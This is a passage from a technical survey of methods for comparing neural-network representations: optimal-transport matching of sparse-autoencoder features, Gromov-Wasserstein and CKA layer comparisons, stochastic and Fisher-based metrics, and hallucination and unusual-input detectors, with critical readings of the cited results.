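Cao and colleagues represent a feature by the tokens on which it is strongest. To match a target feature in layer A with a feature in layer B, they proceed as follows:

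1. They run the model on a corpus and keep the 500 tokens on which each feature is strongest.
2. They divide each strength by the feature's total over those tokens, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. They represent every token by its activation in layer A, whichever layer the feature comes from. This works because the model computes an activation for each token at every layer.
4. They compute each feature's weighted mean in this shared space and keep the 25 layer-B features with means closest to the target's.
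5. They use Sinkhorn's algorithm to compute the transport distance from the target to each of the 25, with Euclidean distance as the cost, and choose the nearest.

The shortlist in step 4 makes the method practical by reducing the number of transport problems needed to match 16,000 features against 16,000 candidates from 256 million to 400,000. But it excludes good matches whose means are too far from the feature's mean.

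#### A case with two contexts per feature

Suppose activations have one coordinate, and layer 13's activations on two tokens are 0 and 4. A target feature in that layer has strengths 3 and 1 on those tokens. Dividing the strengths by their sum gives the target weight 0.75 at 0 and 0.25 at 4, so its weighted mean is 1.

Layer 12 has two candidates. Feature X has strength 30 on each of the same two tokens, so it has weight 0.5 at 0 and 0.5 at 4. Feature Y has strength 8 on each of two other tokens, where layer 13's activations are 0.5 and 1.5. The best transport plan from the target to X is:

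| | X's token at 0 | X's token at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Target's token at 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Target's token at 4 | 0 | 0.25 |

The distance from the target to X is 1, because a quarter of the mass moves by 4 and the rest stays in place. The best plan to Y moves all the mass by smaller amounts, but the distance is larger, at 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 2.5 = 1.25. The method therefore matches the target with X, which is active on the same tokens. Comparing means would pick Y, whose mean is 1 like the target's, while X's is 2.

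The scale of X's strengths (30) does not affect the result because the weights depend only on the ratio between strengths. Cao and colleagues prove this in general, so the method needs no correction for layers with different scales.

#### When a finite sample gives the right match

The distances are estimated from the tokens in one corpus, and another corpus would contain different tokens. Cao and colleagues define a feature's margin as the difference between its true distances to the best and second-best candidates. If every estimated distance is within ε of the true one and the margin is more than 2ε, the estimated nearest feature is the true nearest. At worst, the best candidate looks ε farther away than it is and a competitor looks ε closer, which shrinks the gap between them by 2ε. In the toy case the margin is 0.25, so errors below 0.125 cannot change the match.

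The "right" match here is the feature nearest in transport distance on an unlimited corpus, which may not mean the same thing to a person. The guarantee also assumes a search over all candidates, so it holds for the actual procedure only if the true match is on the shortlist.

The condition may be hard to meet in practice. Sampling error shrinks slowly in high dimension, and the sample here may be as small as the 500 tokens kept per feature. With ten effective dimensions, 500 tokens would only roughly halve the error from using one token. Repeating the matching with the same settings gave between 86% and 98% of features the same match, depending on the layers. Features with small margins are the most likely to change matches.

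### Results across layers

Cao and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, two small and now old models. For each pair of layers, they sampled 100 target features and matched them using every method. The language model gpt-oss-120b then wrote a caption for each feature from the tokens on which it was active and labeled each pair of captions as similar, maybe similar or different.

The table gives the percentage of pairs judged similar. The ranges are 90% intervals over five runs of the judge.

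| Model and layers | Transport | Cosine similarity of decoder vectors | Euclidean distance between decoder vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 ± 1.9 | 66.2 ± 1.8 | 55.6 ± 2.6 |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 ± 2.2 | 20.0 ± 1.7 | 22.2 ± 1.9 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 ± 2.3 | 12.4 ± 1.0 | 10.0 ± 1.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6 ± 2.0 | 20.4 ± 1.5 | 17.2 ± 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6 ± 2.9 | 10.0 ± 1.0 | 6.6 ± 1.1 |
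| Gemma-2-2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8 ± 2.1 | 8.4 ± 1.5 | 8.0 ± 0.8 |

In Gemma, transport found about three to four times as many similar pairs as the better decoder method. In GPT-2, its lead was within the error ranges, both between layers 5 and 6 and between layers 5 and 11.

The ranges also leave out the error from sampling features, because the judge rated the same 100 features in every run. With 100 features, a score near 60% has a sampling error of about 8 points either way at the 90% level. Comparisons between methods are more precise because all methods used the same features, but gaps of a few points still mean little. The 38-point gap between layers 12 and 13 is far too large to be sampling error.

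The difference between the two models probably comes from where the autoencoders were placed. The GPT-2 autoencoders were trained on the residual stream, which changes gradually from layer to layer, so decoder vectors in neighbouring layers are comparable. The Gemma autoencoders were trained on MLP outputs, and there is little reason for two MLP blocks to use the same direction for the same concept. If so, the large gain applies to autoencoders on MLP outputs and may not carry over to the residual stream.

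Another way to use decoder vectors is to match neighbouring layers and chain the matches together. In GPT-2 this did much worse than matching layers 5 and 11 directly, scoring 7.8% with cosine similarity. This is about what one would expect if each of the six steps were right two times in three and the errors were independent, since the whole chain would then be right 9% of the time.

#### The judge and the downstream loss

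The judge reads captions based on the tokens where a feature is active. Transport uses the same kind of information to match features, while the decoder methods don't. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how well each method fits the test. A pair of features with similar effects on the output but different typical tokens would count as a failure.

Captions can also miss real matches. Balagansky and colleagues found almost no matched pairs with the same meaning in the early layers of Gemma 2, but the paired features still had some tendency to activate together. They suggest that features in those layers may be harder to describe.

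Cao and colleagues also ran a test that needs no judge. They rebuilt the activations with the target features replaced by their matches, then measured the model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next token. Their method had strong results, and they take this as evidence that the matched features have similar functional roles.

The losses are too close to support this. Between Gemma's layers 12 and 13, the loss was 2.74784 with transport and 2.74774 with cosine similarity, although the judge approved almost three times as many of the transport matches. Between layers 0 and 25, a chained decoder method had the lowest loss, although the judge rated only 5.2% of its pairs similar. The GPT-2 losses vary more. Transport had the lowest loss between layers 0 and 11 (3.828), but Euclidean distance between decoder vectors did better between layers 5 and 11 (3.800 against 3.806). Similar losses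 may only mean that the replaced features contribute little to the prediction.

### Grouping the nodes of a circuit

The same distance can simplify feature circuits, which are graphs of how features influence one another as a model produces an output. A circuit may have hundreds of nodes, and researchers often group similar ones into "supernodes" by hand.

Cao and colleagues automated this step. A circuit spans many layers, so they represent each token by its activations at all layers, joined into one vector. They compute the transport distance between every pair of nodes and use these distances to cluster the nodes with a standard algorithm. Activation norms grow in later layers, so those layers presumably dominate the distances.

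They tested the method on 200 circuits of 50 features, reducing each circuit to five supernodes. A language model captioned a supernode from some of its features, then had to pick out the supernode's other features from a mixture. Half the mixture came from outside the supernode, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 61.5 ± 1.5 | 68.1 ± 1.7 |
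| Grouping by a language model | 60.2 ± 1.3 | 65.7 ± 1.7 |
| Cosine similarity of decoder vectors | 53.5 ± 1.4 | 66.6 ± 1.7 |
| Euclidean distance between decoder vectors | 55.6 ± 2.0 | 55.6 ± 1.8 |

Transport came first in both models, but its lead over the runner-up was within the error ranges. It clearly beat decoder vectors in Gemma. It also needs no captions, which a language model has to write for every feature before it can group the features.

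For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the method produced supernodes similar to those in an existing manual analysis. Cao and colleagues also looked for features that often share a supernode across many circuits. In circuits that continue number sequences, they found one group of features that detects opening brackets and another that recognises repeated patterns. These examples are encouraging, but Cao and colleagues did not score them.

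### Digit addition, judged by people

Captions are too coarse to separate features that all concern arithmetic. Cao and colleagues therefore used features whose meanings people can see directly. They gave Gemma-2-2B the 100 sums of two single digits, recorded how strongly each feature activated on the equals sign, and plotted each feature's results as a 10 × 10 grid. A feature for "the first number is 5" appears as one bright row.

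They then matched features within a single layer, so that the decoder methods would not be at a disadvantage. Volunteers ranked the candidate matches for 100 target features without knowing which method had chosen each one, and they placed the transport matches substantially higher than the other methods' matches.

This is better evidence than the captions because the grid shows what each feature does on every test input. A simpler method would have been to correlate the two features' grids and pick the candidate with the highest correlation.

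### Replacing each distribution by its mean

The comparisons so far test two changes at once. Cao and colleagues replaced decoder vectors with the contexts where a feature is active, and they compared those contexts using transport. To separate the effects of these changes, they also compared only the weighted means of each feature's contexts in the shared space. The table shows six of these comparisons, with the same scores as before.

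| Task | Transport | Mean only |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, GPT-2 layers 5 and 11 | 23.2 ± 2.2 | 22.4 ± 2.3 |
| Matching, GPT-2 layers 0 and 11 | 17.2 ± 2.3 | 19.6 ± 1.1 |
| Matching, Gemma-2-2B layers 12 and 25 | 33.6 ± 2.9 | 39.6 ± 0.7 |
| Grouping, Gemma-2-2B, 50 features | 60.5 ± 1.4 | 56.4 ± 1.4 |
| Grouping, Gemma-2-2B, 200 features | 64.0 ± 0.7 | 62.4 ± 0.8 |
| Grouping, GPT-2, 200 features | 73.7 ± 1.0 | 71.0 ± 0.9 |

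Cao and colleagues state that distributions outperform single vectors in all their main experiments, but their matching results contradict this. Between Gemma's layers 12 and 25, the mean scored 6 points higher than the distribution. It also found about four times as many similar pairs as cosine similarity between decoder vectors, which scored 10.0. So between those layers, the whole gain over decoder vectors came from looking at where features are active, and the transport step either made no difference or made the matches slightly worse.

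Transport improves grouping by 2 to 4 points, and Cao and colleagues report that it also did better than the mean on digit addition. The shape of the distribution plausibly matters more there, because if a model represented digits along a line, a feature for "0 or 9" and a feature for "4 or 5" would have the same mean.

Another of their experiments varied the number of contexts kept per feature. In Gemma, and between neighbouring layers in GPT-2, matching improved when they kept more than one context and levelled off somewhere between 16 and 256. This doesn't show that shape matters either, because a mean over 16 contexts is also more reliable than a single context.

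Sampling error in high-dimensional distances may be one reason transport does poorly across distant layers. In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates, two samples from the same Gaussian were at least 87 apart. A feature whose contexts were all at the Gaussian's mean would be only 64 away, so a search for the nearest feature would choose it over a feature with the identical distribution. Real activations are less extreme, and any context that two features share can be matched to itself, which adds nothing to the distance. But features in distant layers probably share fewer contexts, and comparing means mostly avoids the problem.

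### Comparing activity token by token

A simpler method, which none of the baselines covers, is to take the cosine similarity between the two features' activations on the same text. This is the average product of their activations on each token, divided by the square root of the product of their average squared activations. It equals 1 if the activations are proportional and 0 if the features are never active together. It needs no shared space because it compares two lists of numbers. Transport can also match features that are active on similar but different tokens, but only running the comparison would show how much that helps.

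Suvorikova and colleagues give a reason to expect this activation similarity to work well. If the rest of the network is linear, the similarity between the effects of removing two features equals their activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between their decoder vectors after the network has transformed them. The effects therefore can't be more similar than the activations, although features that are always active together can still have unrelated effects.

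They instead use transport to compare whole autoencoders trained on the same layer. Each feature is a point whose mass is its share of the total squared strength, and the cost of moving mass between two features falls as their activation similarity rises. The transport plan shows how each feature's mass in one autoencoder is divided among the features of the other.

Unlike nearest-feature matching, this method can handle a feature that one autoencoder splits and the other keeps whole. In autoencoders for a tiny model trained on children's stories, two features both responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". The transport plan sent 98.75% of the first feature's mass to the second, but that made up only 54.76% of the second feature's mass, so the second feature also covers something else. Nearest-feature matching would show only that the two correspond.

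The transport plan depends on the text used to compute it. The average transport cost between autoencoders was about 2.6% higher on stories about families than on stories about animals, and nearly two thirds of the difference came from changes in how much each feature was used. Suvorikova and colleagues also warn that a large share of transported mass doesn't show that two features have the same meaning or the same effect on the output.

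## Comparing layers and whole networks

An ordinary Wasserstein distance needs a cost for moving each point of one set to each point of the other. If one layer has 128 coordinates and another has 512, there is no such cost. If both have the same number of coordinates, we can compute the distance, but it depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. For example, if we rotate the activations that one layer passes on and change the next layer's weights to undo the rotation, the network's outputs stay the same, but the Wasserstein distance between the old and new activations can be large.

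Most researchers avoid this by comparing how the inputs relate to each other inside each layer. The usual score is centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each layer, researchers subtract the mean activation and make a table of the dot products between every pair of inputs' activations. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. It equals 1 when one layer's activations are a rotated and rescaled copy of the other's. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is similar but correlates tables of distances. Both take little computation, so they are the baselines for other measures.

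### Gromov-Wasserstein distance

The Gromov-Wasserstein distance is also computed from the distances within each set, but it uses the best matching between the two sets' points. Suppose a transport plan sends mass from points *i* and *k* in the first set to points *j* and *l* in the second, respectively. The plan's total then includes the squared difference between the distance from *i* to *k* and the distance from *j* to *l*, multiplied by both amounts of mass. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance is the smallest total over all plans, although some definitions take a root of it.

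For example, suppose layer A has one coordinate and gives three inputs *a*, *b* and *c* the activations 0, 3 and 7. Layer B has two coordinates and gives them (3, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 4). The distances *ab*, *bc* and *ac* are 3, 4 and 7 in layer A, and 3, 4 and 5 in layer B. Matching each input with itself distorts only *ac*, by 2, which contributes a squared difference of 4. Each of the nine ordered pairs of inputs has weight 1/9, and *ac* is counted in both orders, so the total is 2 × 4/9 = 8/9, the smallest that any plan achieves.

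Suppose layer C gives *a*, *b* and *c* the activations 7, 0 and 3. The three distances are again 3, 4 and 7, in a different order, so the Gromov-Wasserstein distance from layer A is zero. But *a* and *b* are the closest pair in layer A and the farthest apart in layer C. RSA, which matches each input with itself, gives a correlation of −0.5. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance allows any point to match any other, which is useful when we don't know which points correspond. When the same inputs go through both layers, we know the correspondence, but the Gromov-Wasserstein distance doesn't use it.

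Computing the Gromov–Wasserstein distance exactly is a quadratic assignment problem, as *Transfer Learning on Edge Connecting Probability Estimation under Graphon Model* (2025) notes, and such problems quickly become intractable as the number of points grows. Practical solvers start from a transport plan and improve it in steps. Each step solves an ordinary transport problem, with costs that depend on the current plan, and moves partway towards its solution. The time grows roughly as *n*³ for *n* points in each set, and the solver may stop at a plan that is only locally optimal. *Distance-Matrix Wasserstein Statistics for Scalable Gromov–Wasserstein Learning* (2026) proposes a substitute meant to scale better. The method repeatedly samples a few points from each set, records the distances within each sample, and computes an ordinary Wasserstein distance between the two collections of distance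 matrices.

### Finding groups of similar layers

In *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations* (2024), Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues used the Gromov-Wasserstein distance to divide a network into groups of layers that might each compute a separate function.

The first test used a case with a known answer. A transformer with three blocks learned to add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 59, add the second number again and take the remainder after dividing by 31, then add it once more and take the remainder after dividing by 17. The blocks were trained one at a time so that each learned one step, and the distance was computed from each of 93 internal representations to each step's result. The end of block 1 was closest to the first result and the end of block 2 was closest to the second, both of which are correct. For the final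 result, nine representations were about equally close, including the ends of blocks 2 and 3.

They also compared the 93 representations with each other and found three groups, which they link to the three functions. But the groups don't line up with the three blocks, which have 31 representations each. The largest group runs from about 20 to 44 and from 52 to 72, so it includes parts of all three blocks. The groups may reflect the type of representation, such as the intermediate products of attention, more than the function that a block learned.

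Next, they fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 12 blocks, to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. Before fine-tuning, all the blocks looked alike. Afterwards, a clustering algorithm applied to the distances separated blocks 1–8 from blocks 9–12. Runs with three random seeds gave nearly the same groups.

To test the boundary, Gao and colleagues froze the early blocks and trained only the later ones, together with a final classifier.

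| Blocks trained | All | 8–12 | 9–12 | 10–12 | 11–12 | 12 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 97.87 | 97.47 | 97.43 | 97.19 | 96.70 | 93.11 |

Freezing block 8 caused a drop of 0.04 points and freezing block 9 a drop of 0.24, which the paper presents as support for the boundary. But the drop keeps growing with each block, and freezing block 11 causes by far the largest, 3.59 points. The same pattern would appear if there were no boundary and later blocks gradually mattered more.

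Another experiment kept only the first few blocks. Four blocks scored 97.86% on Yelp, almost as good as all twelve. However, the blocks identified using the distance were the last four, so this result mainly shows that the task needs little depth. On a second sentiment dataset, two blocks scored 91.86% while four and eight blocks both scored 90.25%, which suggests that differences of a point or so are noise.

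CKA gave similar groups in BERT, though with more variation inside them. In a small image classifier, Gao and colleagues judged by eye that the Gromov-Wasserstein distance gave the clearest divisions, while CKA and RSA changed gradually from layer to layer. Clearer divisions are not necessarily more accurate.

One argument for the method is that it ignores the order of the neurons in a layer. Distances between activations already ignore that order, so RSA has the same advantage. The transport plan adds only the freedom to match an input in one layer with a different input in another. In a batch of 16 reviews, the best plans between BERT layers used this freedom and did not match each review with itself. It is hard to see what it would mean for one review at block 3 to correspond to a different review at block 8.

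*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) compared Gromov-Wasserstein distance with CKA on newer models, using 256 passages and every pair of layers. The rank correlation between them was −0.86 in Pythia-410M, −0.68 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.47 in OLMo-2-7B. A negative correlation means the two agree, because Gromov-Wasserstein measures difference and CKA measures similarity. They mostly agree in Pythia, the smallest model, and much less in OLMo.

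Gahtan and colleagues kept CKA for their main work because they could calibrate it. Layers of a residual stream look alike partly because each one adds to the same running vector. They summarise the CKA scores as an "effective depth", which ranges from 1, if all *L* layers look the same, to *L*, if none resemble each other. If every layer added an update unrelated to the others, the effective depth would be 2*L*/(*L* + 1), which is below 2 for any *L*. Fifteen of their sixteen models fell below this value. Nobody has a matching formula for the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, so it's unclear how small a distance between two layers would be surprising.

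### Matching image encoders with language models

The Gromov-Wasserstein distance is easier to justify when the two networks process different kinds of data. A vision-language model joins a vision encoder, which turns images into vectors, to a language model. In *Rethinking Model Selection in VLM Through the Lens of Gromov-Wasserstein Distance*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to choose an encoder without training every combination. They took 1,000 images with captions, computed the angles between image vectors and the angles between caption vectors, rescaled one set of angles so that the medians matched, and computed the distance between the two sets. This took about a minute, compared with 68 GPU-hours to train one combined model.

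The encoder with the smallest distance was the best one in all four main comparisons, which covered two language models and two size classes of encoder. The encoder with the highest classification accuracy was the best in two of the four. Across 14 encoders, the absolute correlation with the combined model's final performance was 0.66 for the distance and 0.48 for RSA.

RSA is the most useful comparison here because it uses the known pairing of images with captions, which the Gromov-Wasserstein distance does not. With only 14 encoders, a 95% interval around 0.66 runs from about 0.19 to 0.88, so the lead over RSA could be due to chance.

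### Networks with random responses

All of these methods treat a layer's response to one input as a single point, but some networks respond randomly, so each input produces a distribution of activations. *Representational Dissimilarity Metric Spaces for Stochastic Neural Networks* (Duong, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) introduced stochastic shape metrics to compare such networks. For each input, these metrics take the squared distance between the two networks' response distributions. They average this over all inputs, using the single rotation of the second network's activations that makes the average smallest, and take the square root. The rotation removes the arbitrary choice of axes.

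Networks can be compared using either of two distances between their response distributions. The Wasserstein distance is computed with the order-2 formula for Gaussians, which assumes that each response is Gaussian but avoids the slow convergence of sampled Wasserstein distances in high dimension. The energy distance is computed directly from samples and doesn't assume Gaussian responses.

The Gaussian formula has one term for the means and one for the covariances, and Duong and colleagues can weight them separately. Suppose two inputs have mean responses (−2, 0) and (2, 0) in both networks. In one network, the noise has standard deviation 2 horizontally and 1 vertically, and in the other these values are swapped. The distance is zero if only the means count, and also if only the covariances count, because a quarter turn makes the covariances match. But that turn would misalign the means,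 so with both terms the squared distance is (2 − 1)² + (1 − 2)² = 2 for each input, and the full distance is √2.

One artificial test used 99 networks with identical mean responses, arranged by the scale and correlation of their noise. The full distance, which uses both means and covariances, recovered this arrangement, while CKA, RSA, and comparisons of the means or covariances alone did not.

The main experiment used 1,800 variational autoencoders, covering six training objectives, six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds. These networks compress an image into a Gaussian distribution over a few numbers, so the Gaussian assumption is exact here. Duong and colleagues computed the distance between every pair of networks, then predicted each network's properties from those of its nearest neighbours. Many of the predictions of objective and regularisation strength were more accurate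 when the distance included covariances than when it used only the means.

Comparing the covariances of network responses as well as their means is not always clearly useful. One study trained 339 image classifiers and added noise to the images to make the responses random. Maps of these networks based on the full distance looked much like maps based on means alone. When a network has no randomness, the covariances are zero and the distance compares only means.

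### Sensitivity to small changes in the input

Two layers can give identical activations on every test input and still respond differently to small changes in the input. Suppose the test inputs are whole numbers. One layer's activation is *x*, and the other's is *x* − sin(2π*x*)/2π. On whole numbers the sine is zero, so the activations are equal and CKA is 1. But the second layer's slope at those points is zero, so it hardly responds when an input changes from 3 to 3.01.

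Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, compare networks by how a change in the input affects a layer's activation. Let *J* be the Jacobian from the input to the activation. They choose *k* directions in which the input may change, compute *J*ᵀ*J* along those directions, and average it over many inputs. If the activations have Gaussian noise with fixed covariance Σ, they use *J*ᵀΣ⁻¹*J* instead, which is the Fisher information that the activation carries about the input. The pullback Fisher metric from earlier, by contrast, measures how a change in an activation affects the output.

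The distance *d* between two such matrices is given by the equal-mean Fisher-Rao formula without its factor of ½. The score is exp(−*d*/√*k*), so 1 means equal sensitivity. If one network's activations are simply twice the other's, its matrix is four times as large and the score is 0.25, although CKA would be 1. Dividing each matrix by its total removes this effect of scale. Adding a constant to the activations of one class of images leaves the score unchanged but can change CKA a great deal.

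The first test was to identify corresponding layers in ten small image classifiers trained from different random starts. With 768 directions chosen from the images' main axes of variation, the score matched 93.8% of layers, compared with 94.4% for CKA. With random directions, it matched 85.1%. CKA needs one forward pass per image, while the score needs 768 Jacobian-vector products, so there is no reason to use the score for this task.

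Comparing networks' sensitivity to input changes is useful for finding out how the networks differ. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani compared standard image classifiers with ones trained to resist small adversarial changes to the image. Using one group of models, they found the smooth image deformations for which the sensitivity of standard and robust models differed most. On new images and new models, these deformations separated standard from robust models more than three kinds of control deformation did, for every robust training method they tried. This is a sensible check, since robust training is meant to change sensitivity. But all the controls were other ways of choosing deformations, so the experiment doesn't show that an activation-based score would have missed the difference.

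The Fisher score's clearest advantage over CKA came from recordings of mouse visual cortex. The mice saw striped patterns that varied in orientation, stripe width and position. For each recording, the researchers found the most similar recording from a different mouse and counted a success if it came from the same brain area. The success rate was 45.8% with the Fisher score and 28.8% with CKA, compared with 16.7% by chance. Leaving out the noise covariance reduced the Fisher score's success rate to 22.2%, so the gain depended on measuring the noise. CKA was slightly better at matching recordings by depth within one area, at 48.3% against 46.6%.

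### Similar outputs, different representations

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (NeurIPS 2025) that two models can give nearly the same outputs and still have dissimilar last layers. They study models whose output probabilities come from a softmax over dot products between the final activation and one unembedding vector per label. Earlier work had shown that if two such models have exactly the same output distributions, and their vectors span the whole space, then their final activations are linear transformations of each other. Nielsen and colleagues show that a small KL divergence between the output distributions does not guarantee even an approximately linear relationship between the activations.

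Two models can have a small KL divergence between their outputs and very different activations, because KL divergence weights each label by its probability. Suppose both models give the right label 99.8%. One gives "cat" 0.19% and "dog" 0.01%, and the other gives them the reverse. The KL divergence is only 0.005, but the models disagree about which wrong label is more plausible, and the geometry of the final layer reflects that. In the proof, the labels' vectors are arranged around the space in a different order in each model, and then all the vectors are lengthened. Both models grow more confident in the same answer, so the KL divergence approaches zero while the activations stay the same. In a simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related activations, stayed at or below 0.001.

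They then define a different distance between output distributions, based on how much the differences in log-probability vary across inputs and labels, with unlikely labels weighted as much as likely ones. If this distance is at most ε, their measure of dissimilarity between the two models' representations is at most 2*M*ε, where *M* is the number of coordinates. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2*M*), which is about 0.0001 for 4,096 coordinates.

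The failure may also happen in ordinary training. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional final layers and compared two runs with almost equal test losses. The "truck" images lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one run and between "automobile" and "horse" in the other. However, the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so their outputs were not close, and the example shows only that models that perform almost equally well can have different representations. On artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other in both the new distance and their representations.

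## Detecting hallucinations and unusual inputs from hidden states

Activation distributions may also help show when a network is likely to be wrong. An input unlike the training data may produce activations far from the usual ones. When a language model hallucinates, giving a fluent but false answer, its hidden states may be distributed differently from when it answers correctly.

A detector turns such differences into a score for each input or answer. Researchers usually report its AUROC, which for hallucinations is the chance that a randomly chosen false answer scores higher than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

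### Unusual inputs to image classifiers

The standard measure of an activation's unusualness is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the familiar activations. If a neuron's outputs on familiar inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, an output of 6 is 3 standard deviations from the mean, which is a Mahalanobis distance of 3. With several neurons, the inverse of the covariance matrix rescales the differences from the mean. In 2018, Lee and colleagues used this distance to build a detector for image classifiers, with one mean per class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. The detector scores a new image by its distance from the nearest class mean.

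The Mahalanobis distance uses only the mean and covariance of the familiar data. Gomes and colleagues chose the Fisher-Rao distance for their detector, Igeood, because it can also use the spread of the unusual data. If familiar activations have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unusual ones have mean 1, the Mahalanobis distance between the means is 1, whatever the spread of the unusual activations. The Fisher-Rao distance is 0.98 if the unusual activations have standard deviation 1, and 1.64 if they have standard deviation 3.

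However, this example compares two distributions, whereas a detector usually receives one input at a time. A single activation has no spread, so the spread has to come from other unusual inputs or substitutes for them. If the detector uses the same spread for every new input, then with one coordinate and one class it ranks inputs exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does, as with any plain shift.

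Mahalanobis and Fisher-Rao distances can rank activations differently when there are many coordinates. For example, if the coordinates are independent, an activation 10 standard deviations from the mean in a single coordinate has the same Mahalanobis distance, 10, as one that is 1 standard deviation away in each of 100 coordinates. With equal spreads, their Fisher-Rao distances are 5.6 and 9.8, so the Fisher-Rao distance gives much less weight to a single extreme coordinate.

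Igeood can also work from a classifier's output probabilities alone. It finds a typical output distribution for each class and sums the Fisher-Rao distances from a new output to all of them. A low total marks an unusual input. If there are ten classes and each typical output puts all its probability on its own class, a fully confident prediction has a total of 9π, about 28.3, and a prediction spread evenly over the classes has a total of 25.0. This version therefore largely measures the classifier's confidence.

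Gomes and colleagues tested the version of Igeood that uses only the network's outputs on two architectures, with three familiar datasets and nine unusual ones, and found it competitive with the best methods of the time. For the version that also uses hidden layers, they measured the share of unusual inputs caught when the detector lets through 95% of familiar ones. On average, this share was 11.2% higher than with Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector when they tuned on examples of unusual inputs, and 2.5% higher when they tuned on adversarial images, which are images altered slightly to fool the classifier. The smaller gain is more relevant to anyone who doesn't know in advance what the unusual inputs will look like. Unlike the Mahalanobis detector, Igeood ignores correlations between coordinates, so the two detectors differ in more than the distance they use.

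### Several answers to the same question

More recent work applies the idea to language models, for example by asking a model the same question many times and comparing its answers. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) asked ten models with 7 to 32 billion parameters a set of 200 questions, such as who won the men's Boston Marathon in 2022. They collected 150 answers to each question from each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the answers true or false, and its labels matched human ones on 87.9% of a sample of 1,000.

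Ricco and colleagues used a separate, smaller model to turn the text of each answer into a vector, instead of using the hidden states of the models that wrote the answers. For each question, they measured the distance between every pair of true answers and between every pair of false ones, then computed the Wasserstein distance between these two sets of distances. A large value means that one kind of answer is more tightly clustered than the other, and the true answers were usually the tighter group.

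Averaged over questions and models, the Wasserstein distance was 1.02, compared with 0.34 with shuffled labels. It was above the average shuffled value for 87.6% of questions. About half would be above it by chance, so this is not the share of questions with a statistically significant difference, but the threefold gap between the averages is clear. A gap remained (0.82 against 0.31) when word endings were removed to reduce differences in wording.

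A difference in tightness doesn't make it easy to classify a single answer. On average, a true answer and a false one were only 1.13 times as far apart as two answers of the same kind. Ricco and colleagues therefore used labelled answers to find the direction that best separates true from false, as measured by the Fisher ratio from linear discriminant analysis. They projected each new answer onto this direction and used Wasserstein distances to decide whether it fitted the true or the false answers better. Trained on two thirds of the answers to a question, the method correctly classified 87.2% of the rest.

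But calling every answer false would be right about 81% of the time, because about that share of the answers were false. For Mistral-7B, that rule would score 87.6%, slightly more than the method's 86.8%. The method improves on the rule much more for Phi-4, from 66% to 85%, because Phi-4 gave more true answers. The method also learns a separate direction for every question and model, and Ricco and colleagues did not test whether a direction works for other questions. Someone who can label 30 answers to a question already knows the correct answer, so the method seems impractical as a detector unless directions carry over to other questions.

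Ding, Hu and Fan (2026), in *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models*, detect hallucinations from hidden states without labels. They sample ten answers to each prompt and treat the middle-layer activations of each answer's tokens as a distribution. To save computation, they randomly project the activations to 128 dimensions. They then compute the exact order-2 Wasserstein distance for each of the 45 pairs of answers.

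AvgWD is the average of these distances. EigenWD scales the distances by their median, converts them into similarities, and measures how far the answers split into separate groups. Because of the scaling, doubling all the distances leaves EigenWD unchanged.

The table gives the average AUROC over four datasets: two of questions about a passage, one of maths problems and one of news summaries. The last column shows the best of five baselines for each model. The baselines use the same ten answers. They include the overlap in the answers' wording, the number of different meanings among the answers, and two measures that reduce each answer to a single vector.

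| Model | AvgWD | EigenWD | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.715 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.743 | 0.744 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.732 | 0.735 | 0.718 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.701 | 0.690 | 0.691 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.722 | 0.710 | 0.700 |

AvgWD beat the best baseline for every model, but only by 0.01 to 0.02. The sampling error of a single AUROC is about 0.02 for a dataset of 500 prompts, so the consistency of the lead is stronger evidence than its size. Ding and colleagues did not include the distance between two answers' average activations as a baseline. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether the transport step helped or whether comparing middle-layer activations would work well without it.

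AvgWD did better on short answers about a passage (0.74 to 0.82 on the CoQA question dataset) than on news summaries (0.63 to 0.69). It also relies on the model's answers varying. On Qwen3-8B, it averaged 0.70 at the standard sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are) but 0.64 at a very low one. A model that gives the same answer every time will get a low AvgWD value, whether that answer is true or false.

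For models whose activations are not public, Ding and colleagues feed the answers to a smaller open model, the reader, and use its activations instead. They report that this significantly outperforms all the baselines on answers from GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek's chat model, though with ten answers EigenWD came first in 11 of 18 combinations of model, reader and dataset. The choice of reader mattered a lot. On maths problems answered by DeepSeek's model, the AUROC was 0.89 with Llama-2-7B as the reader and 0.75 with Qwen3-8B.

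### Where a line of reasoning goes wrong

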